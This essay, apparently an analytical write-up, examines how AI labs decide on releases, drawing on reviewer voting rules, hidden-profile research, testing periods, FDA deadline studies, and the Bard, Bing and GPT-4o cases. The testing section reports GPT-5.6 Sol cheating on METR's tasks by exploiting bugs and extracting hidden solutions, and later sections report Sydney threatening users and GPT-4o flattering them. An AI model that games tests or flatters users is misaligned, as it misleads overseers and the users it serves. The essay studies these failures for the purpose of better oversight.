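A single reviewer with a veto would stop 30% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. Five reviewers who decide by majority would therefore stop only about half as many faulty models. When most reviewers can't see a given fault, they outvote the one who can.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed how an organization should choose between such rules. In their committees, every member evaluates a project and a minimum number must approve it. In a hierarchy, each level sees only the projects that the level below has approved, so everyone must agree. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. Requiring more approvals keeps out more bad projects but also rejects more good ones. The best number depends partly on the ratio (1 − a)L / aG, where a is the share of good projects, G is the gain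 from accepting a good one and L is the loss from accepting a bad one. The higher this ratio, the more approvals the committee should require.

In the invented launch, a month's delay costs $150 million and a missed fault does $20 billion of damage. The chance of a fault is 1% before the review and falls to 0.3% if none of the five reviewers flags the model. It is 1.1% with one flag, 4% with two and 14% with three. The break-even chance, above which delay is worthwhile, was 0.75% for everyone together and 5% for the lab alone. One flag should therefore be enough to delay the launch, but a lab that counted only its own gains and losses would require three. With the same reviews, it would stop 16% of faulty models instead of 83%.

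This is a good reason to let one reviewer delay a launch when the damage could be enormous and the decision-maker has an interest in going ahead, but it doesn't apply to small updates.

The blocking rule should also change as the group grows. If the lab doubles the number of reviewers to ten and still lets any one of them block, it stops 97% of faulty models but also 65% of sound ones. If it requires three flags instead, it stops 62% of faulty models and 7% of sound ones, which is better on both counts than five reviewers with a two-flag rule. Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should generally require more approvals, but that this number should rise more slowly than the committee's size. More reviewers can therefore reduce both missed faults and false alarms, though with diminishing returns. Sah (1991) notes that making a completely reliable system from unreliable parts would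 take an infinite number of parts, and so have an infinite cost.

The delay also depends on how the lab arranges the reviews. If each review takes a week, five people reviewing at the same time finish in a week, while five reviewing one after another need five weeks to approve a model. The error rates are the same if everyone must approve. Reviewing in sequence saves some work because it stops at the first objection, so a faulty model goes through fewer than three reviews on average. But a lab in a hurry would probably rather use more of its reviewers' time than delay the launch by another month.

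These calculations treat each reviewer's error rates as fixed, but people may try less hard when others share the work, which psychologists call social loafing. If each of the five flagged a faulty model only 20% of the time because they expected someone else to catch the problem, the one-flag rule would stop 67% of faulty models instead of 83%. That is still far more than one careful reviewer would stop.

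Sah and Stiglitz also assume that reviewers report only whether they approve. Real reviewers can explain what they found, and a group that combines its findings can reach the right answer even when every member starts out wrong.

### Hidden profiles

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people have to decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person has two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so all three would vote guilty. If they pooled their facts, they would have three reasons to acquit and two to convict.

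Psychologists call such a problem a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) suggests a practical test for one. People with all the facts should get the answer right at least 80% of the time. Before they talk to each other, people with only their own share of the facts should get it right no more than 20% of the time.

This could easily happen in a release decision. Everyone at the meeting has seen the good benchmark scores, but only the biologist knows about one odd answer on growing a virus, and only the security tester knows that a safeguard failed twice last week. Each problem looks minor beside the scores, but the two together might be enough reason to hold the model back.

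*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment. Psychology students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate, four of them bad. Candidate A also had eight good facts and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good and eight neutral.

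In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Members of some groups also each read all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones, to make B look better. Together, the four members of each group still had every fact about every candidate, and the researchers warned them that other members might know things they didn't.

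Of the 18 groups whose members knew everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion seems to have made matters worse in the groups that leaned towards B, where support for B rose from 61% of members beforehand to 75% afterwards. After the discussion, members also remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had known from the start.

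Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at first, so in some groups they led two members to favour B and two to favour C, but this didn't help. All seven groups that found A despite the divided information happened to include at least two members who already preferred A.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members knew everything, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of its members' unique facts that it mentioned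 at all. The correlation with the share of the discussion spent on those facts was only 0.25.

Mentioning each fact therefore seems to matter more than dwelling on it. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, reached a similar result with groups of three who had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected their decisions. A chair can let people repeat the benchmark scores, as long as the biologist also gets to mention the odd answer.

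### Group size and time to talk

Stasser and Titus's explanation for these failures also suggests why a bigger meeting may not help. A fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. With twelve people, the shared fact comes up 99% of the time, but the unshared fact still comes up only 30% of the time, and perhaps less because each person gets less time to speak. The eight new members may bring facts of their own, but most of those will also go unmentioned unless the group has a way to draw them out.

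The experiments on group size are consistent with this, though they cover too narrow a range to show how sixty reviewers would do. Nicholson and colleagues list changes in group size among the measures that improved neither information sharing nor the decision. Sharika and colleagues gave groups of three to six people a hidden profile about hiring a university lecturer, with up to 15 minutes to discuss it. Of the 44 groups they analysed, 23 got the right answer. The successful groups had 4.6 members on average and the others had 4.7, and a statistical test favoured no real difference over a real one by about three to one.

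More time to talk didn't clearly help either. The successful groups in that study typically talked for 9.3 minutes and the others for 8.2, a difference too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. Across 45 comparisons from earlier experiments, the preference for shared facts was weaker in groups that had less than half an hour to talk. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, and a 30-minute limit is very different from a launch date that a company has already announced. These results suggest that adding another hour to an approval meeting won't help much by itself, but they have no bearing on whether testers need another month with the model.

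### Facts before opinions

What group members say first seems to affect a decision more than how long they talk. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments on this. In one comparison, some participants learned which option their supposed fellow members preferred, though these preferences were invented. Of these participants, 28% solved the problem, compared with 61% of those who weren't given any preferences. They did worse even though some of the invented preferences favoured the right answer.

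The researchers then tested real groups face to face. The right answer was found by 40% of groups that exchanged facts about the options before giving their preferences, but only 7% of groups that began with preferences. Once people had heard one another's preferences, they paid less attention to the facts. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90% of group discussions begin with members stating their preferences.

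These experiments changed what people said first, but didn't test whether the most senior person should speak last. Still, a chief executive who opens a meeting by saying the model looks ready gives everyone a preference to react to, and it probably influences them more than a fellow student's would. A lab could easily avoid this by having each reviewer circulate written findings without a recommendation, and asking for recommendations only after everyone has read them.

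The wording of the task can also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) describes an experiment in which groups had to identify the culprit in a crime. Some groups were led to think they had enough evidence to solve the case, and others to think they didn't. When members held different clues, 67% of the groups that thought they had enough evidence found the culprit, compared with 35% of the others. They also talked more about the critical clues. Reviewers asked to find the fault most likely to cause a disaster might likewise discuss the critical evidence more, and decide better, than reviewers asked only whether they feel comfortable with a release. But they may also raise more false alarms, because a model may have no serious fault to find, whereas the crime in the experiment had a culprit.

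Nicholson and colleagues describe several other attempts to improve such decisions. Groups did better when they had to rank all the options, and when members knew who had information on what. In their own hiring exercise, Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their choice had gone badly wrong and to explain why, which improved both the exchange of information and the decision. In one study, having members argue for an assigned side brought out more unshared facts but didn't improve decisions. Making a group answer to an outside audience improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision. That last result suggests that holding one executive responsible won't by itself bring out what the reviewers know. It doesn't refute the case for doing so, since an executive's incentives are far stronger than a student's.

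### Groupthink

Labs' critics often worry about groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularized in 1972. He proposed that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so badly that they stop examining the alternatives properly. His evidence came from case studies of American foreign policy, such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Studying disasters can't show how often close-knit groups make good decisions, so groupthink was a hypothesis that still needed testing. Laboratory tests have had mixed results, especially for the idea that closeness causes the problem.

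Hidden-profile research supports the point about wanting agreement. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, in which groups that valued critical thinking solved a hidden profile more often than groups that valued consensus. They also describe experiments in which people rated a fictitious partner more favourably for mentioning facts that fitted what they already believed. When people received the same favourable feedback, they brought up more such facts. A product team could start favouring facts that fit its existing view even if nobody pressured a doubter.

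How well a group decides can depend on whether its members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to find the culprit when everyone had the same clues. When each member had different clues, groups of three acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did best. The strangers tended to combine the conclusions they had already reached, while the acquaintances pooled their information.

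Sharika and colleagues also give little reason to worry that closeness harms decisions. They measured members' heart rates during the discussion, because earlier studies had linked synchronized heart rates to group cohesion. They could predict with about 73% accuracy whether a group would reach the right answer from its patterns of synchrony. They interpret synchrony as a sign that members were engaged with each other. Synchrony may be a result of good discussion, so the finding doesn't prove that closeness improves decisions, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that closeness generally ruins them.

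Groups can also fail without any pressure to agree. People tend to look for facts that support their first impression and to trust those facts more. According to calculations that Nicholson and colleagues cite, this habit alone would make almost half of all groups fail a hidden profile task, even if every member shared everything they knew and the group had no trouble working together.

For AI labs, the main danger therefore seems to be a demand for agreement, which can arise among strangers as well as friends. This partly answers the worry that outside assessors will befriend a company's staff. Friendship may soften what assessors publish, but an assessor who knows the engineers may also learn more from them. In the crime experiment, a group of people who knew each other did well with one outsider among them.

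### From students to expert reviewers

Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers who had just met and had a few minutes to solve a puzzle. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* warns that laboratory groups usually get more information than they would have in real life, so the results may not carry over. The puzzles are also unusual because researchers design them so that the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer. In most releases, the shared evidence probably points to the right one. The finding that groups were eight times less likely to succeed therefore reflects how hard the puzzles are, not how often approval meetings fail.

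Still, experts seem to have the same tendency. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a discussion of how heart specialists make decisions about children, cites an experiment in which medical teams made significantly more wrong diagnoses in cases with a hidden profile than in ordinary ones. They made these errors despite their training and practice in pooling what they knew about patients.

Reviewers at a lab have some advantages over the students. They have days or weeks instead of minutes, and they can write down what they found. They also know which of them is the biologist, and student groups did better when they knew who had what expertise. Working remotely may not hurt much. The 2012 meta-analysis found that groups communicating by computer shared unique information and made decisions about as well as groups in the same room. However, *Zoom and its Discontents* also cites a review in which virtual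 teams had trouble using the information they shared.

Lab reviewers also have reasons to stay silent that students don't. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who objects to a launch could lose their seat, while a student who speaks up for an unpopular candidate risks only brief awkwardness. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much lab reviewers leave unsaid, and extra time or clearer writing won't fix their reluctance to object.

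Some labs may hope to get many reviewers cheaply by using AI agents. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile problems that Li, Naito and Shirado published in 2025. Each agent gets the shared facts and a private clue, and the agents discuss the problem before deciding. Groups of agents reproduced many of the failures seen in human groups. Newer models may do better, and a lab can require every agent to list all its facts before giving an opinion. But copies of one model have the same training and are likely to share its blind spots, so adding more of them probably adds little new information.

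## Whether more testing time finds more faults

Reviewers can only pool what testers have found, and testers need time to find it. How much time they need is less clear. OpenAI released one model after about six months of safety work and another after a week of tests for catastrophic risks. People at the company disagreed about whether the week was enough.

### From six months to one week

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about six months testing it and making it safer, and released it the following March. A person who tested GPT-4 later told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. If so, a lab that stopped testing after a week would have missed them. But the account doesn't establish whether those capabilities were hard to find or testers just tested for them late. The six months also included changes to the model,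 so the figure overstates the time spent looking for faults.

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o after one week of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The company's leaders had set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people told the Post that safety team members felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

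But a member of OpenAI's Preparedness team said the week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed", and a spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. In the weeks before the launch, the team had rehearsed so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. It had also lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

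The fallback plan is the best part of OpenAI's defence because it let executives act on a bad result without giving up the launch date, but it couldn't help with a fault the tests missed. The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results, so the hurry affected both the people gathering the evidence and those interpreting it. The Preparedness team member who defended the tests also said that the team told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

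GPT-4o's later record doesn't show who was right. Employees had expected the model to pass, and a careless test of such a model would probably give the same result as a careful one. Another month of tests on biological weapons would also not have revealed at least one of its problems. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress could become less reliable over a long conversation.

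### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days instead of months to test a model, in this case o3. One tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). People involved told the Financial Times that their tests had become less thorough and that they lacked resources (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

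Their complaint about fine-tuning is more informative than the number of days. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialized data. A malicious user might do this to make the model better at designing a pathogen, for example. OpenAI had promised to test for this, but the tests require custom data and outside experts, and the company had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models. Its safety report on o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. If the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI was leaving out one of the slowest and most expensive tests.

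A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the version it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Some testers have had longer since then. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. In 2026, OpenAI took about four weeks to judge whether Astra had reached the Critical level. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had tested the model's safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release and was still testing them during the limited preview.

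Intensive testing can be short. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, which ten people working full time could do in about two and a half weeks. Labs tend to report this kind of figure and seldom give the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, so it is hard to say whether testing periods in general have recovered since 2025.

### Late and missing system cards

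Labs have released some models without any report on testing. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on March 25, 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its model card on August 20. Between those dates, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results.

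These gaps may sometimes be signs of hurried testing, as critics claimed, but a lab can also finish its tests on time and write them up late. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, nearly three months after the launch, though even its critics agreed that it had run the tests in May. A prompt system card is also poor evidence of long testing, since a lab can write a clear one after only a week of tests.

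A missing report shows that the lab was willing to release a model before outsiders could check its reasons. Staff who have to publish their results by launch day may also notice that they never ran one of the tests, and delaying the report removes that safeguard.

### When a short final test is enough

Defenders of short final tests argue that most of the testing can happen before the model is finished. Suppose a model is considered dangerous if it scores 60 on some test, and a checkpoint from a month before the end of training scores 30. If no earlier model gained more than 10 points in its last month, the finished model should score about 40 at most. The lab can then spend three weeks examining the checkpoint and an afternoon confirming that the final version scores roughly what it expected. If the checkpoint had scored 55, the finished model could score about 65, so the lab would need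 to test the final version thoroughly.

METR reasoned in a similar way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model. After testing GPT-5, it had concluded that small further improvements to such models were unlikely to create a danger of models automating AI research or copying themselves beyond human control. It then needed to establish that the new model was a small improvement. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 42 minutes. This measure, called the time horizon, was in line with the existing trend, and METR found no change in design or training that would alter its conclusion.

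This is a good argument for measured capabilities that grow steadily, but it is weaker for behaviour. Late in training, a lab teaches the model what to refuse, how to treat users and how to use tools, and a small change there can matter a great deal even if test scores barely move. The argument is also risky when a model improves faster than its predecessors, because the margin is based on their record.

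A lab that relies on a safety margin should say so beforehand. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a safety margin between tests and did not require testing every final model. OpenAI's framework at the time seemed to call for testing the final model, so a rushed final test was harder to defend there.

The other argument for short testing periods is that automation has made testing faster. A test with 500 tasks of two hours each would take one copy of a model 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A hundred copies running at once would finish in ten hours. If a lab can run all its tests overnight, a week is enough to run them, study the failures, adjust the safeguards and run everything again. GPT-4's testers had far less automation, so the difference between their six months and a later team's week is partly due to better tools.

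Some tests take a long time however many computers a lab has. The length of a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work depends on how fast people learn. Astra's attack on a hardened browser took 29 hours, so a test that stopped after ten would not have shown it. If an agent begins to misbehave in its third week on a project, running a hundred copies for a day will not reveal the problem. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects such problems to become more common as labs build models with memory, large groups of agents, and models that work on very long tasks.

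### What another month can find

In an invented example, testers have the same chance c of finding a fault on each day of testing. The probability that they find it within d days is then 1 − (1 − c)^d. The table applies this formula to the week of testing that GPT-4o got, the four weeks that METR had with GPT-5 and the six months before GPT-4's release.

| Chance of finding the fault each day | One week | Four weeks | Six months |
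|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 19% | 57% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 16% |

Extending testing from one week to four helps most with the fault that has a 3% daily chance of being found. Testers will usually find the obvious fault in the first week, and they will probably miss the rarest one even after six months. The six months before GPT-4's release would have been useful for finding faults of the middle kind, which the tester who spoke of two months may have seen.

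With more testers, a lab can test for fewer days. If ten teams work independently and each has a 3% daily chance of finding the fault, together they have an 88% chance of finding it within a week. Ten teams running the same standard tests would do much worse, for the same reason that reviewers who rely on the same evidence add little to one another's findings.

If the tests can't detect a fault, its daily chance of being found is zero, and more time won't help. For instance, OpenAI had no test for excessive flattery when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks this is a general problem with the risk of people losing control of AI, and writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to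 tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

METR (2026) ran into a related problem when testing GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated. It exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The difficulty was not an outdated version or hidden reasoning, since OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and access to the model's raw chain of thought. Depending on how METR treated the cheating, the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270. Another month with the same tasks would mostly have produced more cheating. METR could have used the month to build tasks that are harder to cheat on, but the extra time would have helped only because METR knew what was wrong with its test.

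### Drugs approved just before a deadline

AI labs have released too few frontier models, and published too little about testing times, for anyone to compare how long they tested with how many serious faults emerged later. The records on medicines are much better. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to review 90% of new drugs by a deadline. The deadline was 6 months for priority drugs and 12 months for ordinary ones, later cut to 10. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a drug's deadline had passed, the FDA had much less reason to hurry.

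In a 2008 study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. The same was true of 3% of the other drugs.

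The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA had missed several too, and he published his raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The risk was three times as high, down from nearly five times before the correction. Only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second had these problems, so a few changes to the records could shift the result noticeably.

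In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) followed up with more data. They first used data on 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008 to show that deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that didn't exist before the deadlines. For ordinary drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and in month 10 under the 10-month deadline that replaced it. It's hard to explain why the peak moved with the deadline unless the deadline caused it.

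They then looked at what happened to 337 of the more recent drugs after approval. For drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 32.

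Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In 2003, FDA staff told government inspectors that deadlines made them rush this stage. Drugs under the deadline system were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. A hurried reviewer may well understand the drug and still approve too high a dose or leave out a warning.

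### Disputed and independent results

FDA staff never accepted the finding. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 data after correcting what they considered clear errors and adding other factors that could explain the pattern. The link was no longer statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) examined 219 drugs, of which 30 later got a black-box warning and 11 were withdrawn for safety reasons. Neither the timing of the review nor the size of the clinical trials predicted these problems. They concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have foreseen these problems from the data available, in which case more time would not have helped. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the FDA staff were assessing their own agency's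 work and Carpenter was defending his own research.

Two studies by other researchers support Carpenter, though with smaller effects. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted official safety announcements as well as withdrawals and black-box warnings. Products approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events of other products.

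*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) used the calendar dates of approvals instead of the disputed FDA deadlines. It found that regulators in the US, Europe and Asia approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before major holidays. Approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the US but not in other countries. In the US and Europe, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months, and the gap was larger in years when more of the approvals came in December. The December drugs were no more novel than the rest, and companies didn't seem to be saving their riskiest applications for the end of the year.

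The link between deadlines and safety problems is therefore probably real, but weaker than Carpenter's first estimate. Even so, longer reviews aren't necessarily safer. In the study by Downing and colleagues, products the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. The FDA presumably moves fastest when the evidence is clearest, so a short review may indicate an easy case. The risk seems to come from making a decision because the deadline has arrived.

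### What this means for launch dates

For a lab, an announced launch date may be more worrying than a short test. Testers who see something odd after six days can ask for a seventh if nobody is waiting for them, but once the company has announced a date, they have to justify the extra day. The drug research also suggests that a lab should protect the last stage of its review, when it sets limits on the model's use and the Safety Advisory Group reads the results. OpenAI's staff knew this stage would be short for GPT-4o.

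The simplest remedy is to announce the release date after the tests are complete. A lab that can't do this could prepare a tested older version as a substitute, as OpenAI did. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators check drugs approved in a busy period once more before they go on sale. A lab could similarly limit a hurried release to a few users until reviewers have checked it again with no launch approaching.

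annawang proposes a legal minimum instead, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, before a lab could use a powerful new model internally for anything except safety tests. The clock would start when the lab files a digital fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor, so it couldn't test one version and use another. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. A minimum wait would stop a lab from squeezing its tests into a weekend. But it wouldn't make anyone use the time well, and a lab that always launched on day 11 would have recreated the deadline.

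The comparison with drugs has limits, several of which suggest that deadlines could do more harm at a lab than at the FDA. Clinical trials have typically been running for five to ten years when the FDA starts its review, so even a rushed reviewer has that evidence to read, while a rushed lab may not have gathered its evidence yet. A lab also sells the model it is judging, whereas the FDA earns nothing from the sale of a drug. Finally, some users will start attacking a model's safeguards on the first day, while nobody is trying to make a drug more dangerous.

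Other differences favour the labs. A lab can often correct a hosted model within days, while a drug company can't change a pill that patients have already taken. Faults in a model used by millions of people may also surface quickly. But Downing and colleagues found that when a medicine had a safety event, the first one typically came 4.2 years after approval. Few AI models stay in use that long, so a developer may withdraw a model before anyone notices harm that takes years to appear.

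## Whether objections change the decision

More testing time is useful only if the testers' findings can change the decision. In four cases since 2022, people inside or close to an AI company had doubts about a release, and enough information later became public to trace what effect those doubts had. The company dropped its plans in only one case.

### Which objections become public

Four cases can't show how often labs heed objections. An objection usually becomes public because the release went wrong, or because the company announced that it was holding a model back. Suppose staff at a lab object to 100 releases. The lab heeds 70 of the objections, mostly by fixing the problem quietly, and overrules the other 30. Three of those 30 releases go badly enough that reporters cover them, and the lab announces one of the 70 changes it made. Readers would know about four objections and might think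 the lab overrules three in four, although it overrules three in ten.

Companies also choose which of their cautious decisions to publicize. OpenAI gave the news of its August restrictions on Astra first to Axios, which published it as *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Cases in which a lab listened to a mistaken objection are probably the hardest to find, because the model stays unreleased and nobody can prove that it was safe.

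### Google launches Bard

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, ten weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, and had its staff test it. That April, Bloomberg reported their findings, based on internal messages and interviews with 18 current and former employees. One tester called Bard a "pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and got advice that would have ended in a crash, and a third got diving advice likely to cause serious injury or death. An employee posted a message in February asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it.

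Two reviewers of Google's AI products also recommended against launching Bard, according to the New York Times. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their report and, by the newspaper's account, played down the risks. Gennai disputed this. She said the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks they had left out. A group of senior executives from product, research and business then approved a limited launch. On March 21, Google opened Bard to people in the US and UK who joined a waiting list. In May, it dropped the list and expanded access to about 180 countries.

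The testers' examples were specific and alarming, but every chatbot of that period gave some dangerous answers. Executives couldn't tell from the examples whether Bard was worse than ChatGPT, which already had millions of users. To compare them, someone would have had to ask both chatbots the same questions and count the dangerous answers.

Research on hidden profiles gives some support to Gennai's view that reviewers should list risks without giving a verdict. In those studies, groups did better when they exchanged facts before preferences. But the Bard reviewers had already reached a verdict, and that verdict was useful information. If the executives never saw it, they didn't know that the people who had examined Bard most closely thought it wasn't ready.

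The objections had some effect, since Google said it launched Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. No widely reported injury resulted from Bard's advice on flying or diving, and Google could have withdrawn the chatbot at any time. The case is therefore good evidence that executives can overrule their reviewers, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so.

### Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India

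In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review important new models before public release. Late that year, Microsoft tested a new chatbot for its search engine, Bing, on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. He said the board learned about the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

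Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that some of the answers came from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. It said the safety board approved the test later. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's own directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the test.

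The safety board formally had more power than Google's reviewers, because a release needed its approval. But Microsoft was able to start the test without asking, so nobody could object until people were already using the model. A lab can guard against this among its own staff with software that keeps a new model from outside users until the reviewers approve it. Such a restriction is harder to arrange between two companies when one of them owns the computers.

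The test did produce a warning in November 2022, when a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had been rude and dismissive. Microsoft began admitting users worldwide in February 2023. Within days Sydney had threatened some of them and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions at a time. If anyone had treated the complaint as evidence about the coming release, Microsoft might have set that limit from the start. Small trials are supposed to provide this kind of evidence, but they are little use if nobody collects the results for the people deciding on the next stage.

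### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described its own mistake in much more detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the update made the model sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a week later. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which also worried the company.

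OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI typically tests many small changes to a model separately and then combines them. The April update combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with newer data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

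The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Staff ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced model designers talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but most of these covered harm by malicious users. It had tests for deception and made-up facts, which it used mainly to track progress. Finally, it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old version, in an A/B test.

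The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the review did not test for it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

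OpenAI had to weigh two good sets of numbers against vague unease among some of its experts. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

### Why the user test should not have reassured OpenAI

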